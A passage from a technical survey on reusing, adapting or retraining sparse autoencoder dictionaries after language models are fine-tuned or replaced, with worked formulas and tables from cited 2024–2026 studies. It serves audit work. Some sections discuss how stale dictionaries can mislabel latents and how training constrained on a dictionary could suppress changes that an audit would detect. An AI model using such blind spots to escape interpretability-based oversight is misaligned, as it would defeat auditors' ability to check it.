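An old dictionary can also do badly because the new model handles kinds of text that were not in the dictionary's training data. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured this effect separately. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, each with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each model they used three layers, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth. They then tested each SAE on the base model with ordinary web text, on the base model with chat conversations, and on the chat model with the same kind of conversations.

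Moving from web text to conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. About two-thirds of the increase therefore came from the change in text rather than from fine-tuning. The base-model SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models, even though the chat-model SAEs had only a quarter as much training data.

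The Qwen dictionaries lost very little at any step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the many conversations in the base models' pretraining data. If they are right, a team that expects to reuse a base-model dictionary on chat models could avoid much of the loss by including conversations in the dictionary's training data from the start.

Work on image models supports the same conclusion. People often adapt CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to a special type of image. One common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift*, from a 2026 ICML workshop, applied a general-purpose SAE to CLIP models adapted in this way. As the images became less like those in ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the SAE's reconstructions became less accurate, its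 latents became less selective, and the model classified images less well when using the reconstructions. A new SAE trained on the adapted model recovered much of the loss.

Unlike the work by Galichin and colleagues, that experiment cannot separate the two causes. It did not include a new SAE trained on the special images with the original CLIP model, so the improvement could come from the images, the adapted weights or both.

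*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* reports a more favourable result for CLIP, using a lighter form of adaptation that learns additional prompt vectors. The activity of individual concepts changed only slightly, and concepts already present in the original model could explain most of the improvement on common tasks. The two results are compatible because light adaptation to familiar images is an easier case than changing the model for unusual ones.

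### The same latents, used differently

The 2024 researchers thought that a base-model dictionary fits a chat model because the two models' activations are very similar. Galichin and colleagues argue that this is only part of the reason. They ran the same web text through each base model and its chat version and compared the activations on each token. In the median model, the cosine similarity was below 0.9 on 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer.

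For these tokens, they compared the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

$$\text{explained ratio}=\frac{\text{average of }\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\text{average of }\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the SAE must have captured some of what changed. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Galichin and colleagues also divided the number of latents active on both models by the number active on either, and got ratios between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE keeps 100 latents per token, so only about 18 to 67 were active on both models.

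On one view, called feature drift, fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active, and the old dictionary still works because it already has directions for them. Refusal in Gemma-2-2B was examined as an example. Some latents of the base-model SAE became active on harmful requests in the chat model but not in the base model, and interventions confirmed that these latents helped to produce refusals.

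The refusal experiment is good evidence that drift happens, but the evidence that drift accounts for most of what fine-tuning does is weaker. An explained ratio of 0.7 leaves an error 70% as large as the whole difference between the models. The SAE would make part of that error on the base model too, but the rest could include new features. A dictionary can describe an activation only with the latents it has, so a new feature would show up as a larger error or as odd activity in old latents. The low overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how many latents would change after a random shift of the same size.

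Reinforcement learning seems to produce a similar pattern. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics problems. Unexplained variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, while the set of active latents changed by about 28%. This is an easier test than reusing a frozen SAE, because they trained their SAE on activations from all the checkpoints. The SAE also left about half the variance unexplained even at the start.

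Du and colleagues also found that most of the substantial change occurred in about ten latents, too few to have much effect on an average over the whole dictionary. The latents that grew stronger had to do with arithmetic operators, step breaks and mathematical formatting. When they added the directions of these latents to the starting model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less.

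Drift can make an old description of a latent misleading to an auditor even if the description is still accurate. If someone labelled the latent by looking at web text in the base model, the label may not cover the role the latent has taken on in the chat model.

### Deeper layers change more

Most of the 2024 evidence comes from a single early or middle layer. Later layers are a harder test because the changes from fine-tuning accumulate from layer to layer. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured this in Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned model, one each on logical inference, school mathematics, safety and tool use, then passed each copy's activations through dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2. The first three runs used 2,000 training examples each, and the tool-use run used only 50.

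Each cell below gives the cosine similarity between the old and new raw activations, then the similarity between the latent values that the largest dictionary computed from them.

| Training task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Safety | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
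| Tool use | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

Fine-tuning barely changed the direction of the raw activations, but it changed the latents a good deal, most of all at layer 22. The latents kept changing as training went on. In the logical inference run, the latent similarity at layer 22 fell from 0.740 after 400 examples to 0.557 after 2,000.

Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other three tasks, mainly disrupts early layers. The table does not support this, since the safety run changed the latents at layer 22 much more than those at layer 7. Chopra bases the claim on a count of 30 disrupted latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But Chopra listed ten latents for each unusual direction of change, so the counts only show that there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

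Two other studies also found that fine-tuning had a larger effect at the last layer than earlier in the model. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the largest change in any latent's average activity was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer. *DLM-Scope* tested base-model dictionaries on an instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The old dictionaries matched new ones from layer 1 to layer 23 but performed worse at layer 27, which is also the last layer.

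Galichin and colleagues saw no such trend. Among the layers they tested, the share of tokens with clearly different activations was highest in the middle ones. But the latest layers they tested were only about three-quarters of the way through each model, so the damage may still be concentrated in the last few layers. Either way, a good result at a middle layer is poor evidence that a dictionary will work at a late one.

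### What each score can miss

In Chopra's figures, the activations stay almost the same while the latents change much more. This can happen because a latent switches on or off at a threshold, so a tiny change in the activation can be enough to switch it. In the earlier toy dictionary, which has directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and keeps only the largest value, the encoder computes 1.4, 4.1 and 4.12 for the activation $(1.4, 4.1)$, so the third latent is active. If fine-tuning moves the activation to $(1.3, 4.1)$, the values become 1.3, 4.1 and 4.06, and the second latent is active instead.

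The two activations have a cosine similarity above 0.999, but the similarity of their lists of latents is zero. The squared error fell from 1.80 to 1.69, so the reconstruction is slightly better. Real dictionaries have many active latents at once, so one swap has a smaller effect, but the same thing can happen on a larger scale.

The example also suggests that some of the change in latents may be swaps between overlapping latents, though Chopra interprets it as genuine change in what the model represents. One could estimate how much is due to swaps by moving the activations the same distance in random directions and counting how many latents change. Chopra also did not measure reconstruction error, so these dictionaries might still have reconstructed the new activations well. Swaps still matter to anyone who reads the labels, whatever their cause.

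Much of the apparent disagreement about frozen reuse comes from differences in how studies measure it, which can make similar updates look very different. The mathematics version of Mistral had a raw similarity of 0.965 to the original, and its latents had an average correlation of 0.958. Chopra's logical inference run had nearly the same raw similarity at layer 22, 0.960, but a latent similarity of 0.557. The Mistral study used an early layer and the dictionary's own training text, and followed each latent across many tokens. Chopra used a late layer and text from the new task, and compared all the latents on one token at a time.

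Scores based on prediction loss tend to overstate how well an SAE works. In the 2024 Mistral tests, the chat model's normal loss was 1.70, and it rose to 10.37 when the researchers set the layer's activations to zero, a baseline they called very unrealistic. On that scale, an SAE that added 0.2 to the loss would still score $1-0.2/8.67$, or about 98%. Yet an extra loss of 0.2 raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 22%.

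Variance explained can be misleading too. When Borobia and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, the model's perplexity rose from 64 to about 34,000, so it could barely predict text. The official dictionary still explained 0.976 of the variance, down from 0.989. One likely reason is that a few very large values account for most of the variance in this model, so a dictionary can score well by reconstructing those and little else. For this model, the high score shows only that the activations kept roughly the same overall shape after pruning. It doesn't establish Borobia and colleagues' conclusion that people who prune with Wanda can keep their existing dictionaries.

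A more informative check is whether the dictionary can still reconstruct what an auditor wants to study. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this for refusal, using *Gemma Scope* dictionaries from layers 12 to 16 and copies of them further trained on chat data. The old and adapted dictionaries gave similar prediction losses, but the adapted ones reconstructed the direction that controls refusal with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the old ones, a difference the paper calls slight. The squared cosine is the share of the refusal direction's squared length that the reconstruction captures, so the old dictionaries missed about 26% of it and the adapted ones about 4%. An auditor studying refusal would therefore have good reason to adapt the dictionary, even though the prediction losses were similar.

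## Can an outdated dictionary be adapted instead of retrained?

An outdated dictionary can usually reconstruct the new model's activations well after a short run of extra training. Its labels are less reliable, because the extra training also changes the latents, and a changed latent may no longer match its description.

Researchers adapt a dictionary by starting from the old encoder and decoder and continuing to train them on the new model's activations. Each latent keeps its number, and an audit team would like it to keep its label too, since checking labels takes a lot of human work. The saving in compute can be large. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reported in *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* that, for the Mistral chat model, 5 million tokens of extra training did about as well as training from scratch on 800 million. That result covers a single update,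 though, and a developer may update a model many times.

### Five updates in a row

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B through five successive, deliberately harmful updates. In each generation, the model wrote about 5.1 million tokens of text with no prompt, and the researchers then trained it on that text for one pass. The resulting model wrote the text for the next generation. Repeated training of this kind makes a model's output narrower and less accurate, an effect called model collapse. Two members of this team also worked on the pruning study of GPT-2 and Gemma.

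Any further training changes a model, so the team also trained a control from the same starting point, with the same settings and number of tokens, but on a fresh slice of real text in every generation. By the fifth generation, the self-trained Pythia's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's, and the self-trained Gemma's was 1.46 times. Most of the results are differences between the self-trained model and the control at the same generation.

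The researchers tested the original dictionary on every generation, both frozen and fine-tuned on that generation's activations. On Pythia they worked at layer 8 of 12, with three SAE designs and three sizes from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. With every design and size, the frozen dictionaries fell further behind with each generation in reconstruction error, variance explained and the number of active latents. The largest dictionary fell behind the most. Fine-tuning removed most of the gap in reconstruction and much of the gap in sparsity.

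On Gemma, the frozen dictionary's reconstruction was nearly as good as on the control at layer 5, moderately worse at layer 12 and much worse at layer 19. Fine-tuning almost closed the gap at all three layers, so a dictionary that fails badly at a late layer may still be repairable.

Gupte and colleagues then checked whether individual latents were still useful. They used 35 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a passage or the profession in a biography. For each task, they picked the one, two or five latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those alone. They trained another probe on all the latents.

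On Pythia, probes that used only a few latents got worse over the generations, and single-latent probes declined most. Fine-tuning the dictionary did not reverse this. Probes that used all the latents stayed close to the control throughout, so the information was still there but had spread over more latents. Monitoring a concept through a single latent would therefore be less reliable, even though the dictionary's reconstruction scores had recovered.

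In Gemma, by contrast, probes that use a few latents got worse mainly at the middle layer, and fine-tuning repaired most of the damage. Two other tests switch latents off. The first removes latents tied to a misleading cue, such as gender in a profession classifier, and checks whether the classifier then relies on the right information. Both models did worse on this test in later generations, and fine-tuning did not consistently help. The second checks whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's probe, and its results showed no clear pattern.

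The evidence that information spreads comes from one layer of one small model. Gemma's milder result is not good evidence that larger models are safer, because the researchers trained Gemma at a numerical precision that can round small weight changes to zero, so its weights may have changed less than the settings suggest. Each sequence of models also comes from a single training run.

Each fine-tuned dictionary started from the original one, whereas an audit team that maintains a dictionary would probably start from its most recent version. The experiment therefore tests a single repair after a large change, and small errors might build up differently over a series of repairs. The experiment also included no new dictionaries trained from scratch, so it is unclear whether one would have gathered the Pythia information back into single latents, which would have made retraining worthwhile, or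 whether the model itself had spread the information out.

Ordinary continued training, the control, also changed Pythia, raising its perplexity on real text from 23.2 to about 30 in the first few generations. A gap of zero therefore means that a dictionary did no worse on the self-trained model than on the control, though it could still have done worse than on the original model. Most commercial updates probably resemble the control more than the self-trained model.

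### The staleness penalty

Gupte and colleagues explain the recovery in reconstruction with a simplified dictionary, a linear autoencoder. It keeps $k$ directions of the activation and discards the rest, with no sparsity rule. Suppose that the activations $\mathbf{x}$ have an average of zero. Their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. If the matrix $P$ projects an activation onto the kept directions, the average squared error is the variance in the discarded ones:

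$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-P\mathbf{x}\|^2=\mathrm{tr}\big[(I-P)\,\Sigma\big]$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The error is smallest when $P$ keeps the $k$ directions with the most variance.

An update changes the covariance to $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$. A frozen dictionary still uses $P_{\text{old}}$, so its error is $\mathrm{tr}[(I-P_{\text{old}})\Sigma_{\text{new}}]$. A fully adapted one uses the best projection for the new activations, $P_{\text{new}}$, and its error is $\mathrm{tr}[(I-P_{\text{new}})\Sigma_{\text{new}}]$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the staleness penalty:

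$$S=\mathrm{tr}\big[(P_{\text{new}}-P_{\text{old}})\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}\big]$$

The penalty can't be negative, because no projection of the same size has a smaller error on the new activations than $P_{\text{new}}$.

For example, suppose activations have three independent coordinates and a dictionary keeps two of them. The coordinates have variances $(5, 3, 1)$ before the update and $(5, 1, 3)$ after it.

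| Dictionary and model | Coordinates kept | Variance kept | Error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old dictionary, old model | 1 and 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Old dictionary, new model | 1 and 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Adapted dictionary, new model | 1 and 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.89 |

The penalty is $3-1=2$. The formula gives the same answer, because $P_{\text{new}}-P_{\text{old}}$ has $(0,-1,1)$ on its diagonal, and multiplying these entries by the new variances and adding the results gives $0-1+3=2$.

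In this example, one coordinate replaces another completely, but most updates would only tilt the important directions. If the second kept direction tilts by an angle $\theta$ towards the third, the penalty is $2\sin^2\theta$. A 10-degree tilt gives a penalty of only 0.06, which would help to explain why frozen dictionaries often do well after a short fine-tune. Five such tilts in the same direction add up to 50 degrees and give a penalty of 1.17, nearly twenty times as large. A good result after one update therefore doesn't reliably predict how the same dictionary will do after several.

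A dictionary's error can rise even when the dictionary is not stale. If the update had doubled every variance to $(10, 6, 2)$, the old dictionary's error would have doubled from 1 to 2, but the best directions would be the same and adapting it would not help. In a real SAE, larger activations can also push more latents over their thresholds without any change of direction. A team can estimate how much error staleness adds by comparing the frozen dictionary with an adapted copy on the new model. Comparing the frozen dictionary's scores on the old and new models is less useful, because the difference also reflects changes in how hard the activations are to reconstruct.

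In the self-consumption experiment, fine-tuning closed most of the reconstruction gap between the self-trained models and the controls. If this account is right, most of that gap came from the dictionary being stale, and the new activations were not much harder to reconstruct. The linear model leaves out sparsity and can't predict which layers will drift, so it is useful for understanding why a stale dictionary performs worse, but not for estimating how much worse.

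### How good reconstruction can hide wrong labels

The staleness penalty depends on the space that the kept directions span together. It says nothing about the individual directions, and those are what people label. Let the columns of a matrix $W$ be the $k$ kept directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Then $P=WW^{\top}$, and the latents are $\mathbf{z}=W^{\top}\mathbf{x}$. Now rotate the directions within their space by a matrix $Q$, so that $W'=WQ$. The reconstruction stays exactly the same:

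$$W'W'^{\top}=WQQ^{\top}W^{\top}=WW^{\top}$$

But the latents become $\mathbf{z}'=Q^{\top}\mathbf{z}$. Suppose latent A is 1 for French and −1 for English, and latent B is 1 for formal text and −1 for casual text. (A linear autoencoder allows negative values.) A rotation of 45 degrees turns them into $A'=(A+B)/\sqrt2$ and $B'=(B-A)/\sqrt2$.

| Text | A | B | A′ | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, formal | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
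| French, casual | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| English, formal | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| English, casual | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

A probe that uses both new latents can still identify French perfectly by computing $(A'-B')/\sqrt2$. A probe that uses $A'$ alone can classify at most three of the four texts correctly, because casual French and formal English both give 0. Anyone who still reads $A'$ as "French" would miss the casual French text, and no reconstruction score would reveal the mistake.

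Training that rewards sparsity would favour the rotated pair here, because only one of the new latents is active on each text, whereas both old ones are. A real SAE can't use negative values, so it might instead learn a separate latent for each combination, such as formal French.

The Pythia results are consistent with this explanation, since probes on a few latents got worse while probes on all of them did not. Gupte and colleagues present the argument only as a possibility and have not shown that fine-tuning rotated the latents in their dictionaries.

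### Latents that move when the model does not

Researchers often follow latents through training to see how a model changes. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) initializes each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous checkpoint's. Activations change gradually during training, so the later dictionaries need less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers also describe fine-tuning dictionaries to find differences between models.

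When a latent moves in such a chain, the model may have changed, but the dictionary's additional training could also have moved the latent by itself. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data and code for an anonymous 2026 paper, separates the two causes. The researchers followed five fine-tuning runs of a small model, one supervised and four using reinforcement learning. They trained 112 dictionaries, one at each of four layers for each of 28 checkpoints across the runs.

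In the control, called a null step, the base model's dictionary was retrained by the same recipe on activations from the unchanged base model. Because the model is fixed, any change in the latents must come from the retraining.

The comparison uses the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction before and after retraining. Suppose the average similarity is 0.80 after a real update and 0.81 after a null step. These are drops of 0.20 and 0.19 from a perfect similarity of 1, so retraining alone can account for 95% of the apparent drift.

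For JumpReLU dictionaries at layer 18, the share was 95.1%. It fell to 91.3% after correcting for latents that had frozen and could not show drift, so changes in the model could explain less than a tenth of the movement. The researchers drew no conclusions from layer 23, where none of their dictionaries reconstructed the activations acceptably. They also discarded an earlier set of BatchTopK dictionaries because of a fault in how the threshold was trained. Their repeats vary only the dictionary training and use the same fine-tuning runs, so the share could differ for another update.

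The model may have changed in important ways even when the share is high, because the share is an average over all latents and the important changes may involve very few of them, as in the reinforcement learning run where Du and colleagues found most of the substantial change in about ten latents. The result is more worrying for anyone planning to adapt a dictionary, because the extra training may move the latents enough to put their labels in doubt, even if the update barely affected the model. When a frozen dictionary still works well for the latents an audit relies on, leaving it unchanged is safer.

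However, a label describes when a latent is active, and a latent's direction can change without changing when it is active. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (*Features have life history. And we should care*, 2026) trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models. They matched latents by their activity on the same text and picked out about 50 per model that persisted through most of pretraining. After the first 1% of training, the activity of these latents was already close to its final pattern, but their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones.

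This result probably makes the labels look better than they are, because the researchers selected the latents for having stable activity. It also comes from pretraining, where the model changes much more than in a typical update. Still, it is a reason to compare a latent's activity on the same texts, as well as its direction, before and after adaptation. A null step would provide the baseline for both comparisons.

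Directions matter more for steering. When Stecher and colleagues put the early directions back into the final Pythia-160M dictionaries, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the selected latents. A team that steers with a latent would need to retest it after adaptation even if its label still holds.

Improved scores after adaptation also need a baseline, because extra training can improve a dictionary even when the model hasn't changed. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, gave finished dictionaries a short extra run of 25 million tokens on the model they were built for, with an objective that rewarded preserving the model's predictions as well as its activations. The dictionaries then added 20–50% less to the model's prediction loss. If a team adapts a dictionary with a similar objective and the prediction loss improves,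 some of the gain may have nothing to do with the update.

Karvonen's extra training also had mixed effects on other tests. For ReLU dictionaries, individual latents became better at identifying concepts, but scores on the test with misleading cues got worse. A team that adapts a dictionary should therefore test it on the task they need it for.

Frozen dictionaries, such as those Chopra used, avoid this movement. So does training a single dictionary on activations from all checkpoints, as Du and colleagues did, but an audit team can't get activations from models that don't exist yet.

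A compromise is to freeze the encoder and train only the decoder. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes this for steering image generators. The researchers trained the decoder on a small set of new activations and drew 20% of the training samples from the old data to limit drift. With a frozen encoder, the same activation always switches on the same latents, so the labels remain valid as long as the new model represents its concepts in the same way. If it represents them differently, the encoder will switch on the wrong latents, however well the decoder learns to compensate.

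### Cheap retraining and reproducible latents

If adapting a dictionary puts its labels in doubt anyway, a team might prefer to train a small new one. The October 2026 study *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tested how much data that takes. It compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million, using four SAE designs for Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B.

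On Gemma-2-2B, as on Qwen3-8B, 5 million tokens were enough for nearly full reconstruction, and 25 million generally closed most of the remaining gap. Scores for how well a language model could describe the latents did not change consistently with the amount of data, and some smaller budgets gave higher scores than larger ones.

The latents themselves were much less reproducible. The researchers paired each latent in a small-budget dictionary with one in the 500-million-token dictionary, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. In the table, "same partner" means both pairings gave the same latent. A "strict match" also requires a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both directions. The figures are for Gemma-2-2B.

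| Training tokens | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Having the same partner is not enough to justify copying a label from one latent to the other. In one moderately aligned pair, the small dictionary's latent responded to words about medicine, especially cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a closely aligned pair, both latents responded to comparatives, such as those followed by "than". A team that used paired latents to copy labels between dictionaries would have to discard or recheck most of the BatchTopK pairs.

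These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how well two dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens from different random starts would match. They may also be too high if the dictionaries shared a random start, as those in the pruning study by Borobia and colleagues seem to have done. In two of the study's three example pairs, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the random starts were different.

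A quick return to good scores is weak evidence that a new or adapted dictionary has meaningful latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that most decoder directions in a JumpReLU dictionary were still very close to their random starting values after 10% of training, although reconstruction had already levelled off. It also reports that dictionaries trained for Gemma-2-2B with the encoder or decoder fixed at random values remained competitive with fully trained ones on standard tests.

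Longer training can make dictionaries from different random starts more alike. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a tiny transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but the dictionaries kept growing more similar for over 1,000 passes. Their average similarity eventually reached 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries is still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

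A team that stops training a new dictionary as soon as reconstruction levels off may get latents that depend largely on chance. This favors adapting a well-trained dictionary, which at least starts from latents that had a long training run. A small new dictionary is better suited to taking a quick look at a new model, or to serving as a reference for testing whether the old dictionary is stale, than to replacing a large set of checked labels.

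The 5-million-token result could also understate the computation needed to adapt a dictionary. The researchers kept 1% of the activations from each batch in a stream designed for 500 million tokens, so their sample was much more varied than a single block of 5 million tokens. A team could get a similar mix by recording a few tokens from many documents, but the model would still have to read the text before each recorded token. Storage and dictionary training would shrink a hundredfold, but the computation needed to run the model would fall by less.

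### Changing the model to fit the dictionary

Researchers can also keep the dictionary fixed and train the model instead. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted a frozen SAE into a model, so that later layers received its reconstructions instead of the original activations. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which brought its predictions closer to those of the original model without the SAE.

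Training on 15 million tokens this way removed 30–55% of the prediction loss that the Gemma 2 dictionaries added. The benefit was larger with several dictionaries inserted at once. With seven in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78. The method was designed to make models work better with a dictionary in place, which helps researchers trace how latents in different layers affect each other. It was not designed to keep old dictionaries usable after an update.

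Adapting the model with LoRA would not fix a stale dictionary's labels either. For JumpReLU dictionaries, the LoRA matrices are only in the layers after the SAE, so the SAE receives the same activations and activates the same latents, and any wrong labels remain wrong. The later layers only learn to work with the flawed reconstructions, which lowers the prediction loss and could give a false impression that the dictionary fits.

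Karvonen objects more generally that the method alters the model people are trying to interpret. An auditor may therefore examine a model that differs from the deployed one. Chen and colleagues trained the altered model to match the original's predictions on general text, but it could still behave differently in rare situations that such text doesn't cover. It might also reach the same answers in a different way. A developer could avoid the mismatch by deploying the altered model with the SAE inside, but its predictions would be slightly worse. There is little reason to accept these drawbacks, since Karvonen got slightly better results by briefly fine-tuning the SAE and leaving the model unchanged.

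Another option is to limit how far the latents can move while the developer is fine-tuning the model. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, developed this approach to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. They run the same text through the original model and the one in training, and measure the average change $d_i$ in the activity of each latent $i$. In the version that stores no old data, training adds the penalty

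$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} p_i\,\max(0,\,d_i-\varepsilon)^2$$

where $F$ is the number of latents and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of change allowed without a penalty. The weight $p_i$ is near 1 for latents that the new task does not use and near 0 for those it uses heavily. A second penalty applies if the latents needed for the new task change too little.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2 9B on eight tasks in sequence, using frozen dictionaries at three layers. The average final score was 0.539 with the penalty and 0.379 without it. A standard method that protects individual weights scored 0.524, which differs from the penalty's score by no more than the variation between runs. How well this kind of constraint works depends on the quality of the dictionary. For Llama-3.1-8B, the public dictionaries explained only about 57% of the variance on the researchers' data, so they had to train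 a new one first.

Karvonen's objection does not apply here because the developer would deploy the constrained model itself. The method might also keep a dictionary's labels accurate for longer, although Ning and colleagues built it to preserve skills, not to support audits. But the penalty covers only changes that the dictionary can detect, so the model can still change in other ways. An audit with the same dictionary would find few changes partly because training had suppressed the detectable ones, and the auditor would need another tool to look for the rest.

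## Can a newly pretrained model be connected to existing tools?

Researchers can connect old tools to a model that shares no weights with the original, at least when both models are fairly small. They run the same text through both models and train a connector that converts between their activations. Training the connector takes little computing, but establishing that the old labels are right on the new model is harder. The connector also can't supply a label for a concept that the old model never represented.

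The simplest connectors are rotations like the ones McCann fitted between copies of Pythia-70M. They work only when both models' activations have the same number of dimensions, so a successor with a wider residual stream needs a more flexible map.

### Finding the same text in both models

A connector learns from pairs of activations, one from each model, for the same piece of text. If the models share a tokenizer, every token gives a pair. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) covers this easy case, connecting smaller and larger models within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families.

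With different tokenizers, "1989" may be one token in one model and two in another. Ognev and colleagues widen a window in each model until all the windows contain the same text, then take the activation at the last token of each window. Across four tokenizers, 93% of windows were a single token in every model. Only 9 of about 11,500 stretches of text failed to align to the end, mostly because of Khmer script or very long numbers. Puri and colleagues avoid the problem by recording only the highest value of each coordinate over a whole sentence, but this discards the information about which word produced that value.

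Ordinary English text causes little trouble, but the special tokens that mark turns in a chat may. Both Ognev and colleagues and Chen and colleagues leave special tokens out when they fit their connectors. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues computed steering vectors for following instructions at the last token of a chat prompt. These vectors transferred poorly, and the researchers suspect that the missing chat tokens were the cause. An auditor who wants to read a model just before it answers should include those tokens when fitting the connector.

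### Translating with a linear map

Chen and colleagues use a technique called model stitching to connect a small model A to a larger model B. They train two affine maps, each consisting of a matrix and a constant vector. One estimates A's activations from B's, $\mathbf{x}_A\approx D\mathbf{x}_B+\mathbf{p}$, and the other estimates B's from A's, $\mathbf{x}_B\approx U\mathbf{x}_A+\mathbf{q}$. Training minimises the squared error of both maps, plus a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back does not return the original.

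To use A's dictionary on B, one could map each activation down, apply the dictionary, and map the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are affine, all three steps collapse into a new dictionary for B. In the notation used earlier, with encoder vectors $\mathbf{w}_i$, decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and constants $b_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$, it has

$$\mathbf{w}_i'=D^{\top}\mathbf{w}_i,\quad b_i'=b_i+\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{p},\quad \mathbf{d}_i'=U\mathbf{d}_i,\quad \mathbf{c}'=U\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{q}$$

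Suppose that A uses two numbers, for French and formality, while B uses three, for formality, sarcasm and French. The map from B to A keeps B's third and first numbers, in that order. A's "French" latent, which reads $(1,0)$, becomes a latent that reads $(0,0,1)$ in B, so its label is still correct. But the activation $(1,5,2)$ maps to $(2,1)$ in A and back to $(1,0,2)$ in B, so the sarcasm would be lost even with a perfect dictionary for A.

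Real transferred dictionaries have the same limitation, since they can only read and write within a part of B's space with as many dimensions as A's. Without further training they did poorly, with variance explained falling from 0.83 on Pythia-70M to 0.48 on Pythia-160M, and from 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B to 0.58 on Gemma 2 9B.

They are more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, a dictionary that started from the transferred one reached about 90% variance explained with 30–50% less computation than one that started from random values. Fitting the maps took only about 1% as much computation as a full training run for the dictionary. (These figures leave out the cost of collecting activations.)

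Transfer saves computation only if a team already has a dictionary for the smaller model. Training one for Pythia-70M took about two-thirds as much computation as training one for Pythia-160M, which is more than the transfer saves. The advantage of a transferred start also seems to shrink as training continues. In rough fits to the Pythia results, error fell with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.16}$ from a random start but as $C^{-0.14}$ from a transferred one. Because the extra training changes every latent, a team would have to check the labels again, as with any adapted dictionary. Chen and colleagues found that the decoder directions moved less from a transferred start than from a random one, but they did not test descriptions of the latents.

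The method of Puri and colleagues, Atlas-Alignment, leaves the dictionary on its own model and translates only the auditor's question. Their reference is a labelled *Gemma Scope* dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. They run the same sentences through Gemma and the new model, and collect the new model's activations in a matrix $A_s$ and the latent values in a matrix $A_c$. They then solve

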